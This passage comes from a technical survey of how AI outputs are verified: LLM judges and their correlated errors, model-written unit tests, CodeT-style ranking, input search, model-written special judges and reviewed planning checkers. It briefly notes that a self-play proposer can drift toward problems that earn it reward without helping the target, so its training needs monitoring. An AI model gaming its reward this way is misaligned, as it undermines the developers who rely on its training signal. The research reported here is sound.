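Heimdall's verdicts went through the same kind of penalty, so the two methods differed in where their scores came from. When Heimdall checked each solution once, the discriminative verifier did better at every budget up to 128 solutions. Heimdall did best with two checks per solution, which lost to the discriminative verifier below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes, and beat it above that. That budget is enough to generate and score about 34 solutions with the discriminative verifier, or eight or nine with Heimdall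 checking each twice. Below it, the extra solutions help more than Heimdall's better verdicts, but above it further solutions add little, because the generator has usually produced the correct answer already if it can find it at all.

The paper's headline result is a 15.3-point lead for the discriminative method at a budget of 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, that is just enough for the generative system to write one solution and check it twice, so it has no alternatives to choose from. At 15.7 minutes it has time for four solutions, and the lead shrinks to 2.8 points.

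A smaller generative verifier would lower the break-even point, and a harder benchmark could raise or lower it. The break-even point should also depend on how much compute it takes to generate each candidate. If a software agent works for hours on one patch, a few pages of reasoning about that patch add little to the total compute. AIME is an unfavourable case for generative verification because its solutions are about as long as the checks.

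Singhi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for mathematics and science problems. Montgomery and colleagues report that, in that study, generative verification needed up to eight times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and gained only slightly with 128 times as much. Singhi and colleagues also found that, as the compute budget C grew, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

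Iyengar adapted this rule to new data, with language models as judges and each verdict using as much compute as a solution. The rule scored 0.05 points below the best split in hindsight on MATH-500 and 1.2 points below it on the science questions of GPQA. Because the rule comes from a different setting, this tests how well it transfers, not the original finding.

### Why more judges may not help

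Averaging several verdicts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each wrong answer has a one-in-four chance of fooling any given judge. If the verdicts are independent, a majority of nine accepts only 5% of wrong answers. But if a quarter of the wrong answers fool every judge and the rest fool none, a majority of nine accepts 25% of wrong answers, the same as a single judge.

Real judges lie in between. Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight language models on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Of 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight. If six of the eight judges accept a wrong answer, a randomly chosen judge has a 75% chance of accepting it, and a majority of nine such verdicts has a 95% chance. Voting makes the verdict that most judges already favour more likely, even when that verdict is wrong.

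Whether this does harm depends on what voting does to correct answers at the same time. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true- and false-acceptance rates with one verdict, and T_k and F_k the rates with a majority of k. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of true to false acceptances, so k verdicts lower it exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

Voting lowers the ceiling when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. More false acceptances don't necessarily lower it, because true acceptances may increase by a larger factor.

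| Benchmark | Effect of nine verdicts on wrong answers accepted | Effect on correct answers accepted | Average precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | 72% to 72% |
| GPQA | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | 57% to 64% |

On MATH-500, the verifier accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones with one verdict, and 95.5% and 53.4% with nine. The condition holds for the pooled rates and 61% of the individual problems, but the effect is small. Using nine verdicts changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the main drawback was the wasted computation.

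On GPQA, most wrong answers were evidently accepted by only a minority of the judges, so voting filtered them out. Nine verdicts raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. But when each verdict used as much of the budget as a candidate, always using nine left too little for candidates. The success rate was then 3.8 points lower than with the best split of the budget, a bigger loss than from always using one verdict.

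The size of the gain is hard to guess in advance. One forecast assumed that the judges had the same error rates on every GPQA question. It predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 candidates, about twice the real gain, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. A more direct test is to run several judges on a few hundred labeled candidates and count how many judges accept each wrong answer. If the count is usually near zero or near the maximum, extra verdicts will mostly repeat the first one.

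### Judging work that has no specification

Unlike mathematics problems, many tasks have no right answers that a developer can use to test a judge. A model's opinion may be the only automatic check for these tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the judge then becomes part of the definition of success. An apparent improvement may only mean that the output suits one judge's preferences or the particular instructions that judge was given.

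*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about possible research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

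At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague shared the preference 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores match these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

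Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the labels on 60% of pairs at its highest reasoning effort, up from 48% at low effort. It was the only model whose accuracy rose with more reasoning both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time. The results of the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could be due to chance. With so few pairs, each accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little and the evidence that reasoning helps is only suggestive.

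Baig and colleagues found two faults that more reasoning didn't remove. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the team hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points. Fable 5 got 69% right on the other 74 pairs, not far below the human figure. A developer using a model as a judge can easily remedy both faults by asking in both orders and averaging the answers, and by leaving out context that the judge shouldn't weigh.

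Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, a shortcut that would fail with a different researcher.

The human benchmark is rough. The 77% figure comes from comparing scores that may have been given by two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair to both sides, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The schedule in the paper matches this estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. The labels are therefore quick expert impressions, and nobody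 has yet carried out the proposals to see which lead to good research.

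## Can a model write the tests that check its own programs?

A developer can run a program in seconds and use a test suite, or set of unit tests, to compare its outputs with the expected ones. The suite checks only the inputs it contains. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 50 randomly chosen tests about 60% of the time, though one well-chosen input would reveal the error. Passing a suite is therefore evidence that a program is correct, but not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on the inputs.

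### Flaws in tests that people wrote

In their experiments with repeated sampling, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite have flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same program. Some of these tests occasionally reject even the recorded correct repair. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The recorded repairs sort the items and pass every time, while a repair that leaves them unsorted passes only on some runs. Leaving out the problems with flaky tests hardly changed the overall results.

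The other example is the CodeContests tests that reject correct solutions. Some accept only one of several valid outputs, and others use inputs that break the problem's rules. A program made many of the dataset's inputs by altering existing ones, and an altered input may be zero where the problem promises a positive number. Correct programs can give different outputs on such an input, so a candidate must produce the one the test expects as well as solve the problem.

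Test suites also miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about repeatedly removing two neighbouring numbers from a list and scoring the difference between them. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, the highest possible total is 159. A program that had passed the benchmark's whole suite returned 167 for this list, because it paired numbers that never become neighbours.

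A larger test suite catches more of these errors. VERINA is a benchmark of programs and formal specifications written in Lean. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) enlarged its test suites more than 83-fold. A language model proposed inputs, a program altered them to produce many more, and the benchmark's reference programs supplied the correct outputs. On the enlarged suites, GPT-5.5's score for writing programs fell from 96.8% to 86.2%.

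Its score for writing specifications fell further, from 68.8% to 44.4%. A good specification must reject wrong outputs, and randomly chosen wrong outputs are too easy to reject. Bai and colleagues therefore had a model write adversarial programs, which give wrong outputs that a flawed specification would still accept.

They also used the adversarial programs to shrink the suites again, by keeping the inputs that exposed the most wrong programs. For a sorting task with seven wrong programs, the input 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 exposes six. It misses the program that only reverses the list, because reversing this list sorts it. The reduced suites gave scores close to those of the full suites. They took 5% longer to check programs than the original suites did, while the full suites took 50% longer.

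Even a few imperfect tests can make extra samples worthwhile. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight programs per problem, used the visible tests to pick one, and graded it on hidden tests. The small model matched a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on one benchmark and beat it by 0.4 to 6.1 points on three others, using less than a quarter of the memory.

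### Choosing inputs and knowing the right outputs

VeriScale can produce thousands of tests because each problem comes with a reference program that computes the correct outputs. A new problem has no such program, so a model that writes tests for it has to work out the correct output for each input, as well as choose inputs that would expose errors.

The second task causes most of the mistakes. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had written for seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, the expected output was at fault in about 80% or more of these tests, and the input was at fault in the rest. The count leaves out inputs that are valid but expose no bugs, so it doesn't show that choosing inputs is easy.

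*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that a model's programs passed tests written by the same model up to 40% more often than they passed the real tests. The difference was at most 5% when the model supplied random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs. On one problem that a model never solved, its programs could pass all its own tests. The models' tests still caught some wrong programs.

### Ranking programs and tests together

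If some of the tests are wrong, rejecting every program that fails one can discard correct programs. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed an alternative that became a standard baseline. A model writes many programs and, from a separate prompt, many tests. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

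Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three programs and five tests for the problem "return the square of a number". If programs A and B square the number correctly and program C doubles it, the five tests could be as follows.

| Test | A and B (square) | C (double) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 gives 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 gives 4 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 gives 9 | Pass | Fail |
| 1 gives 2 (wrong test) | Fail | Pass |
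| 3 gives 6 (wrong test) | Fail | Pass |

The two correct programs pass three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The one wrong program passes four tests, so its group scores 1 × 4 = 4. The method therefore picks a correct program, even though the wrong one passes more tests.

This method raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%, using 100 programs per problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the problems, so better selection could have solved many more. On the harder CodeContests problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, although sampling 1,000 programs per problem produced at least one correct program for 13.9% of them.

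InCoder's accuracy on MBPP rose from 34.4% with its own tests to 50.3% with tests written by code-davinci-002, a much stronger model. With ten tests per problem, code-davinci-002 gained half as much accuracy as it did with up to 500.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement to discard tests that look invalid and keeps the rest as a suite.

### When programs and tests share a misreading

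CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike by chance. The second assumption fails when the model misreads the problem. If the model had written one more doubling program in the example above, the wrong group would have scored 8 and won. Drawing more samples doesn't fix this, because the right and wrong groups grow in proportion.

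One HumanEval problem is to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if that sum is even. The problem statement describes this sum as "sum( first index value, last index value)", which some programs implemented as the sum of the whole list. For the list 1, 3, 2, the first and last values add up to 3, so the correct output is 1, 2, 3. The whole list adds up to 6, so these programs return 3, 2, 1. Four programs with this error ranked above three correct ones.

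With an older model, code-cushman-001, Chen and colleagues found 53 of 164 problems where a correct program existed but wasn't in the top group. They traced about 20% of these to causes such as ambiguous wording, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

The misreading is more likely to carry over into the tests if the model sees its own program before writing them. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had models write tests for them in *On the risk of coding before testing*. Tests written after the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

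Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. The comparison between the two rates is still fair, and it supports the easy precaution of having the model write tests in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the program.

Some common ways of evaluating tests would miss the problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test that expects the faulty behaviour passes on the faulty program and exercises its code, so a developer who looks for passing tests with good coverage will keep it.

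Using a different model to write the tests should help, but the two models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Even programs that fail on different tests can share a mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes programs for a problem about which values on a grid are connected. Several failed on different tests because they all used only totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored its layout.

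### Searching for inputs that divide the candidates

A system can choose among candidate programs without predicting any outputs. It runs all the candidates on the same input, groups them by output, and gives a vote to each candidate in the largest group. After many inputs, it submits the candidate with the most votes. This extends majority voting to programs, which rarely have identical text even when they behave the same way.

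An input contributes nothing to this vote if all the candidates give the same output. This often happens with random inputs, because a program may fail only on a list with repeated values or at the largest permitted size. In tests by Ma and colleagues on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), voting with 16 of the benchmark's own inputs was considerably more accurate than voting with 64 random ones.

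They therefore trained a model to search for useful inputs. It receives a problem and two candidate programs, runs them on inputs of its choice, examines the results, and writes a small program that produces an input. The attempt succeeds if the input is valid under the problem's rules and the two candidates give different outputs. They first trained the 30-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 successful attempts by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for a valid input for which the outputs match, and −1 for an invalid input.

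The table shows the percentage of problems solved by choosing among 64 programs from a generator with 235 billion parameters. Each method used 512 inputs or tests per problem.

| Method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of program | 75.4 | 74.7 | 37.1 | 23.6 | 39.7 |
| CodeT | 80.4 | 79.2 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 46.9 |
| Voting on random inputs | 82.2 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 29.7 | 45.4 |
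| Voting on searched inputs | 84.1 | 82.9 | 48.6 | 31.2 | 50.9 |

Searching beat random inputs by 1.5 to 5.5 points, but it used far more compute, because each of the 512 inputs took a separate session of running and revising code, whereas one short program can produce any number of random inputs. Ma and colleagues matched the number of inputs but not the compute, so the table can't show which method a developer with a fixed compute budget should choose.

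Training also helped. With 64 inputs per problem, the trained model reached 47.3% on OJBench, compared with 43.2% for an untrained model with 235 billion parameters.

The advantage of searched inputs over random ones seems greatest on hard problems. On the hard part of OJBench, searched inputs gave 44.0% and random ones 24.7%. With a weaker generator, though, random inputs did better on medium problems, 82.7% against 80.0%. The sizes of these differences are doubtful. For the stronger generator, searching gained 8, 32 and 34 points over random choice on easy, medium and hard problems, which can't average to the overall gain of 11.5 points unless nearly all the problems are easy.

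A test input can reveal that candidate programs behave differently, but not which one is right. Voting still selects the most common behaviour, so if most candidates share a misreading of the task, it will win however good the inputs are.

In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an agent called Arbiter accepts or rejects each candidate program separately, and the system picks at random among those with the most acceptances. With one call per candidate, the system was more accurate than the strongest published method in all eight settings tested, and using eight calls per candidate improved every result. The comparison with the published method is loose because it used newly generated programs and didn't match compute.

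*Beyond the Verdict* also calculated that a perfect choice among 64 programs from the larger generator would score 92.6% on LiveCodeBench and 62.1% on OJBench. The method of Ma and colleagues reached 82.9% and 48.6% on similar sets of programs, so it still picks a wrong program for many problems where the generator wrote a correct one.

### Problems with many right answers

Comparing outputs doesn't work when a problem has several correct answers. If a task asks for any shortest route through a maze, two correct programs may print different routes. Programming contests handle such tasks with a special judge, a program that checks whether an output meets the requirements.

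In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.6% needed a special judge. About four-fifths of these allowed several correct outputs, and the rest allowed small rounding differences. When the system compared outputs character by character, 59% of the known correct solutions to these problems failed.

ScaleBox has a language model write judges for problems that lack them. Each judge is a program that reads the input, a reference output and the candidate's output, and returns a verdict. Before using a judge, the system checks that it accepts a known correct solution and rejects empty or wrong outputs. If the judge fails this check, the model writes another. To save time, the system runs the judge only on outputs that don't match the reference exactly.

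Zheng and colleagues tested the judges on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions to 27 hard contest problems, using human-written judges as the standard.

| Model that wrote the judges | Correct submissions accepted | Incorrect submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

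With only 27 problems, the differences between the models mean little. Rejecting 86.5% of incorrect submissions sounds good, but it leaves a false-acceptance rate of 13.5%. As an illustration, suppose that a generator solves a task 5% of the time and that GPT-5.2's judge has these average rates on it. The success formula then gives a precision ceiling of

(0.963 × 0.05) / (0.963 × 0.05 + 0.135 × 0.95) = 27%.

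Almost three-quarters of the candidates the system accepts would be wrong, however many it draws. This figure doesn't predict the result on a real task, because each problem has its own judge and the errors probably cluster, with some judges making none and others accepting many wrong candidates. The ceiling would then be near 100% on some tasks and far below 27% on others. Judges for new problems would probably make more mistakes, because there is no reference output or known correct solution to test them against.

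ScaleBox was built for training, where these judges proved useful despite their errors. After training on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions fail exact comparison, Qwen3-8B scored 33.2% on LiveCodeBench when the rewards came from the judges and 27.2% when they came from exact comparison.

### Practising on related problems

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tried another way to handle the missing outputs. Their system writes new problems related to the target problem and trains the generator on them. Inference-time methods usually leave the generator's parameters fixed, but this one changes them for each target.

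The system uses two versions of Qwen3-8B, a proposer and a solver. The proposer reads the target problem and writes a program for a related task. It then writes a problem statement and test inputs to fit that program, and the system runs the program on those inputs to get the expected outputs. These outputs are correct by construction because the program defines the task, so the remaining risk is that the problem statement doesn't match the program.

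For one target, the task was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. The proposer wrote an easier problem, which asks for the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list. The solver earns a reward of 1 when its program passes all the new tests. The proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |r − ½|,

where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, so the proposer learns to write problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

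Yoshiyama and colleagues tested this on 28 recent LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B sometimes solves, but less than 70% of the time. Its average solve rate on them is 27%. With no verifier for the target problem, self-play raised the success rate by 35 percentage points.

Almost all of this gain came from the 19 problems that the model already solved more than 10% of the time, and self-play made almost no difference on the other nine. Self-play also helped little when a strong verifier was available, because the system could sample many programs and keep one that passed.

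Voting on the programs' outputs did slightly better than self-play when the correct behaviour was the most common one. When the correct behaviour was the second most common, voting became much less accurate and self-play did better. When it was third or lower, voting could not select it, but self-play still solved some problems. Practice on related problems can therefore correct some errors that most of the candidates share, which voting cannot do.

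This training takes a lot of computation. Each step includes eight attempts at each of 48 practice problems, so the full 50 steps take 19,200 attempts for a single target, although most of the improvement came within the first ten steps. None of the training carries over to the next target. The proposer can also drift towards problems that earn it rewards but don't help with the target, so a developer would have to monitor the training.

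## How do people correct checking code that a model wrote?

Each special judge in ScaleBox checks solutions to only one programming problem, so people have little reason to read it closely. A checker for a whole kind of task, such as Blocksworld or trip planning, runs on every candidate for every problem of that kind, so it can be worth spending hours on.

### Reviewing the checker instead of the answers

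Suppose a system draws 100 candidates for each of 200 problems. Instead of reviewing all 20,000 candidates, a person can review the one program that checks them. Even if that program takes as long to review as 50 candidates, this is 1/400 of the work, and the same program can be used on the next 200 problems without further review.

Running the checker takes almost no time. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write code that finds the legal moves in Blocksworld. With the fastest version, a laptop-class processor solved 502 small problems in 0.56 seconds. Even the most efficient search generated about 129,000 arrangements of blocks, and the researchers estimate that using GPT-4 throughout instead of the code would have taken 14 days and cost more than $1,000.

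Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* that reviewing rules is also no harder than reviewing plans, because a person checking a plan has to keep the rules for each action in mind anyway. Models also tend to repeat a mistake in slightly different situations, so a person who corrects plans gives the same correction many times.

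The drawback is that a reviewer's mistakes multiply too. An overlooked fault in the checker affects every later candidate tested against the faulty rule, whereas a mistake in judging a single answer affects only that answer.

### Drafting the rules of a planning domain

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft domain descriptions in PDDL, the notation that VAL reads. For each action, GPT-4 received an account of the domain, a description of the action in English, and a list of the kinds of fact it had defined so far. It wrote the action's preconditions and effects, and explained any new kind of fact in English. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because on the first pass it might not account for some furniture having doors, for example, until it reached the action for opening them.

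Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked the errors, including some minor ones such as redundant conditions.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters, preconditions and effects | Errors by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld (changing a wheel) | 13 | 108 | 4 |

The household domain had 2.4 errors per action, while Logistics and Tyreworld had about 0.3. Those two domains come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 had probably seen versions of them in training. A developer's own domain is more likely to resemble the household one.

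Three of the 59 errors were syntax errors, the kind that VAL can detect. The total excludes easier slips, such as using one name for two things, which simple scripts had already caught and sent back to GPT-4. The other 56 errors were factual. For picking up an object, neither the description nor GPT-4's draft required that nothing be on top of it. A reviewer added this condition, without which a checker would accept illegal plans. For slicing food, the draft required the food to be on a cutting board and directly on the furniture at the same time, which is impossible. A checker with this rule would reject every plan that involves slicing.

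The reviewers described each factual error in English and GPT-4 edited the PDDL. Fixing the 56 errors took 59 messages, because GPT-4 introduced a new error twice and the reviewers had to repeat one message. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors and couldn't fix them all even with feedback.

They then tried the corrected descriptions on 27 household and 21 Logistics tasks. GPT-4 alone solved 15% of the household tasks and 0% of the Logistics tasks. When VAL checked its plans and reported errors up to eight times, GPT-4 solved 48% and 33%. Fast Downward, the conventional planner, solved 95% and 100% with the same descriptions. Its only failures occurred because GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal into PDDL, an error that reviewing the actions doesn't catch.

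### Listing and writing the critics for travel plans

Travel planning has no standard domain description. A typical request in one benchmark is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop of generator and critics on 180 such requests in April and May 2024. With up to ten rounds of feedback, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. In Gundawar and colleagues' later study, which also covered scheduling, GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.4% to 25%. All four models are now well out of date.

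As in the scheduling tests, the critics came from the benchmark's own code, so these gains don't measure how well model-written critics work. In a separate test, Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write eight critics, covering the budget, room type, cuisine, transport, completeness, variety of restaurants, variety of attractions, and whether the itinerary is valid. They told it each critic's purpose, the plan format, and which functions and databases it could use. The code typically needed only small repairs, such as changing how it called a function, to match the existing critics. Kambhampati and colleagues add that, with light human supervision, the model could list the types of critic needed.

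This is encouraging, but it is an informal observation, not a measured error rate. It also relied on comparison with working critics, which a developer won't have for a new task.

The list of requirements matters as much as the code. When GPT-3.5-Turbo received feedback from all the critics, 5% of its plans met every requirement. The figure was 2.8% with only the critics for common-sense requirements, and 1.6% with only those for hard constraints, such as the budget. If the model leaves a requirement off the list and the supervisor doesn't notice, bad trips can still pass even if the remaining critics work perfectly.

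### Two functions and a few corrections

Katz and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two Python functions instead of a domain description. The successor function takes a state, such as an arrangement of blocks, and returns every state that one legal move can reach. The goal test checks whether a state solves the problem. An ordinary search program then uses both functions to look for a solution, without calling the model again.

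The same successor function and goal test can verify a plan from any source. The verifier checks that each state in the plan is a successor of the previous one, then applies the goal test to the last state. It is sound if the successor function never returns an illegal move and the goal test never accepts a wrong state. It is complete if the successor function returns every legal move and the goal test accepts every goal state.

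A person who understood the problem read or ran the code, told GPT-4 what was wrong, and repeated this until both functions worked. The table gives the average number of rounds over five repetitions, where 1 means the first draft was right. The last column is an estimate for Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model itself proposes and judges search steps.

| Task | Problems | Rounds, successor function | Rounds, goal test | Model calls with Tree of Thoughts |
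|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,362 | 1.2 | 1 | 102,000 |
| Small crosswords | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5,000 |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 2.8 | 1 | 201,000 |
| Logical deduction | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 600,000 |

Each set of problems therefore needed only two to four calls in total. Katz and colleagues report 100% accuracy with all five versions of the code on all four sets. The crosswords were easier than ordinary ones because the program received ten possible answers to each clue, including the right one.

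Some corrections took little skill. The crossword code crashed on words that didn't have five letters, and the person only had to paste in the error message. The Blocksworld corrections required reading the code. In one version, GPT-4 had used a shallow copy, so changing one arrangement could also change others. In another, the code confused "on" with "on-table" because both begin with the same letters. Katz and colleagues left automating the person's role to future work, and *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the person with unit tests.

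### A missing precondition in Blocksworld

A constructed example shows what such a fault does. Suppose a model writes this function for picking up a block, where the state is a set of facts:

```python
def pick_up(state, x):
    if {f"on-table {x}", "arm-empty"} <= state:
        return (state - {f"on-table {x}", f"clear {x}", "arm-empty"}) | {f"holding {x}"}
    return None
```

The second line checks the preconditions, and the third updates the facts. The code runs without errors, but the second line doesn't require the block to be clear.

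In the three-block problem from earlier, C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. The function lets the gripper pull A out from under C, so a checker built on it accepts the two-step plan of picking up A and stacking it on B. This plan passes the goal test because its final state includes "on A B". A search for the shortest plan would return this illegal plan before the correct four-step one.

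The reviewer can tell the model that a block must be clear before the gripper picks it up. The corrected line is:

```python
    if {f"clear {x}", f"on-table {x}", "arm-empty"} <= state:
```

The reviewer could find the fault without reading the code, by having it list all the legal moves at the start. Only two moves are legal, unstacking C and picking up B, but the faulty function adds a third. Starting with all three blocks on the table would not reveal the fault, because every block is then clear.

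GPT-4 made a mistake with the opposite effect in at least two of the five Blocksworld runs by Katz and colleagues. After stacking a block, its code didn't record that the block was clear. A checker with this fault still accepts the four-step plan, so a reviewer who tried only that plan, the shortest, would miss the fault. But the checker rejects the correct six-step plan that moves C onto B and off again, because it treats C as not clear and so doesn't let the gripper lift it.

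### What reviewers overlook

Some faults get past both the model and the reviewer. Three of the five goal tests that Katz and colleagues accepted for the 24 Game require the result to equal exactly 24. With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, the only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3). A computer rounds 8/3 and ends up with 23.99999999999999, so these tests reject a correct answer. The other two tests allow a tiny difference. The instructions to GPT-4 didn't mention rounding, and a person who thinks of 24 as a whole number has no reason to bring it up. (In the geometry problem that Tao described, the fault was the reverse, a tolerance that let wrong answers through.)

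Other rules are so obvious that nobody writes them down. With the corrected household description, Fast Downward sometimes put a knife that the plan didn't need on a toaster, which no rule in the description forbade. GPT-4's own plans rarely included such steps, though far more of those plans failed.

Guan and colleagues expect reviewers to miss some constraints until they see finished plans, so they suggest reviewing the description again once it is in use. If the planner finds no plan for a task that should be possible, the user supplies a plan that should work, and the validator finds the first step it rejects. Either that step's preconditions or an earlier step's effects are probably wrong. If an accepted plan fails in practice, one of the actions up to the point of failure is probably missing a precondition or effect.

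A misunderstood specification is harder to detect if the reviewer shares the misunderstanding, because the code does what the reviewer expects. Some programs for the HumanEval sorting problem wrongly add up the whole list, and a reviewer who misread the problem the same way would approve a checker with the same error. It helps if someone who hasn't seen the code writes a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail.

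Guan and colleagues propose showing an English translation of the rules to reviewers who don't know PDDL, but these reviewers can only catch errors that still appear in the translation. PDDL experts found the errors in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many errors non-experts would have found.

### Translating each plan into logic

A model can also write a new formal description for each plan instead of one for the whole domain. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this on plans from PlanBench in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. The language model translated each plan and its setting into input for NuSMV, a model checker, which tests whether a system's possible behaviour satisfies a logical formula. Facts became true-or-false variables, and actions became changes to those variables that happen only if the preconditions hold. The requirement became the temporal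 logic formula F(goal), which means that the goal eventually becomes true.

For comparison, the same models also judged the plans directly. The accuracy with NuSMV excludes plans for which the model's translation was unreadable.

| Model | Unreadable translations | Accuracy with NuSMV | Accuracy judging directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 52.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

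Translation made both models less accurate. GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV falls to 89% if unreadable translations count as failures, and using NuSMV took three times as long as judging directly. Most of the errors with NuSMV were false rejections. Among plans with a readable translation, GPT-5 accepted 93.3% of the correct ones, compared with 99.7% of all correct plans when it judged directly. The false-acceptance rates work out to less than 1% for both methods.

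Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 was poor at checking its own work. GPT-5's direct score also suggests that this finding is out of date for simple plans, although GPT-5 did not write the plans it checked.

As with VAL, the verdict applies only to the translation, and some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Because the model writes a new translation each time, a person would have to review every one to catch these errors. With a reviewed domain description, the rules stay fixed, and the model has to translate only the plan and the problem.

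## Can verifier code be corrected automatically?

A person who reviews verifier code has to find each fault and describe it to the model. Describing faults is easy to automate because models respond well to precise feedback, as GPT-4 did when reviewers described the errors in its planning rules. Finding faults is harder to automate because a program can do so only by comparing the code with something reliable. Researchers have used unit tests, a working environment, labelled outputs and formal proofs for this comparison.

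### Unit tests instead of a reviewer

AutoToS, by Cao and colleagues, keeps the two Python functions from Thought of Search (the successor function and the goal test) but removes the person from the conversation with the model. It runs the model's code on a set of tests. When a test fails, AutoToS sends the model the input and the wrong result, and prompts it to explain the mistake and rewrite the function. It calls the model at most ten times per function.

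In the 24 Game, a state is the list of numbers still available, and the tests run in this order:

1. The goal test must accept [24] and reject [], [3], [24, 1], [1, 6, 4] and [1, 1, 4, 6].
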